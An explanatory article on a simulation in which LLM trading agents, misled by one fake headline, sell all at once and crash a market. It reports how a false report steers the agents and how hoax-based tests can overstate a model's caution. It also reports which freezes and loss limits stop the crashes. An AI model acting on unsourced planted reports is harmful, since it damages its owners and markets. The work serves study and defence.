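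Herding has more serious effects in the simulation by Wang and Saxena, whose agents crashed a market after one fake headline. They first reviewed 15 published trading-agent designs. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and the most widely used design took more than four minutes to make a decision. Seven designs had public code, and none of it enforced loss or position limits outside the model. One of the seven papers described a risk agent that was missing from the code. These were research prototypes, and none of the code could place real orders, so a company that connected one to a broker would have to add the limits itself.

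The researchers then asked three models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google what they would do with 300 shares after an unsourced report of an accounting investigation. DeepSeek's and Google's models sold every time and OpenAI's sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole holding. Real hoaxes also led the models to sell, though Google's model seemed to recognize a 2013 hoax about President Obama. It sold only 28% of the time when the report named him, but 96% of the time when it said "the President". Testing with famous hoaxes could therefore overstate how careful a model is.

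In the simulated market, a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%. After the fake headline, 300 agents holding a total of 90,000 shares caused a fall of at least 5% in every run. They caused a larger fall with fewer shares because each sold its whole holding at once, and all their orders arrived within about four minutes. The limit up–limit down pause did not trigger because its reference price, the five-minute average, fell along with the current price.

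The agents could also deepen a crash they hadn't started. When a large outside sale lowered the price by 9.2%, 400 agents running DeepSeek's model increased the fall to 17.3%. When the agents decided every minute instead of every four, the fall reached 35.9%, because they sold again before other buyers had returned.

The two controls that prevented the crashes were a ten-minute freeze on the agents' new orders after an unusually sharp fall, and a loss limit that stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. When the loss limit sold the agent's shares instead of stopping the agent, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits.

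The freeze also caused false alarms. With 400 agents running Google's model, it stopped them an average of 2.4 times in an hour with no shock, because their own purchases moved the price. A looser threshold reduced this to 1.5 times and still prevented the crashes when combined with the loss limit.

Making the agents less alike helped less than one might hope. The table gives the share of runs in which the fake headline caused a crash:

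| Agents | With 200 agents | With 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of DeepSeek's model with one prompt | 93% | 100% |
| Three companies' models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five kinds of investor described in the prompts | 4% | 100% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent deciding at its own interval, from one to ten minutes | 0% | 13% |

Mixing the models hardly helped because all three tended to sell on the headline. Varying the intervals helped the most because it spread out the orders, but the market still crashed in 97% of runs with 600 agents. Diversity increased the number of agents needed for a crash without making one impossible.

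The simulation has a single, thinly traded stock, and the other buyers follow a simple rule. A market five times deeper would need about 1,500 agents. That is only 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and react to the same report. Robinhood's customers must also approve each trade unless they have changed the setting, and these approvals would probably delay many of the sales.

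### Why testing one agent is not enough

Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of selling everything after a false report. If their mistakes are independent, about ten agents sell after each report, and there are almost never more than 30 sellers. If the agents are copies that always make the same choice, all 1,000 sell after about one report in 100, and none sell after the rest. Each agent is wrong 1% of the time in both cases, so testing agents one at a time can't distinguish a safe population from a dangerous one.

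Adding more agents doesn't help much if they share most of their mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair's errors have the same correlation, r, the usual formula is:

independent equivalent = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With ten forecasters, a result of 1.4 means r is about 0.68. At that correlation, 1,000 forecasters would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

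Supervisors also need to measure the whole population of agents. An agent that sells 300 shares breaks no limit, and neither does one that trades a little less than it would under competition. The harm appears only in market-wide measures, such as the number of agents selling at once, their combined profits, or the gap between the share's price and its value. An exchange can add up the orders but doesn't know which model produced them, while a model's developer may not know what its customers' agents hold. A broker that runs agents in its own app can see both, but only for its own customers.
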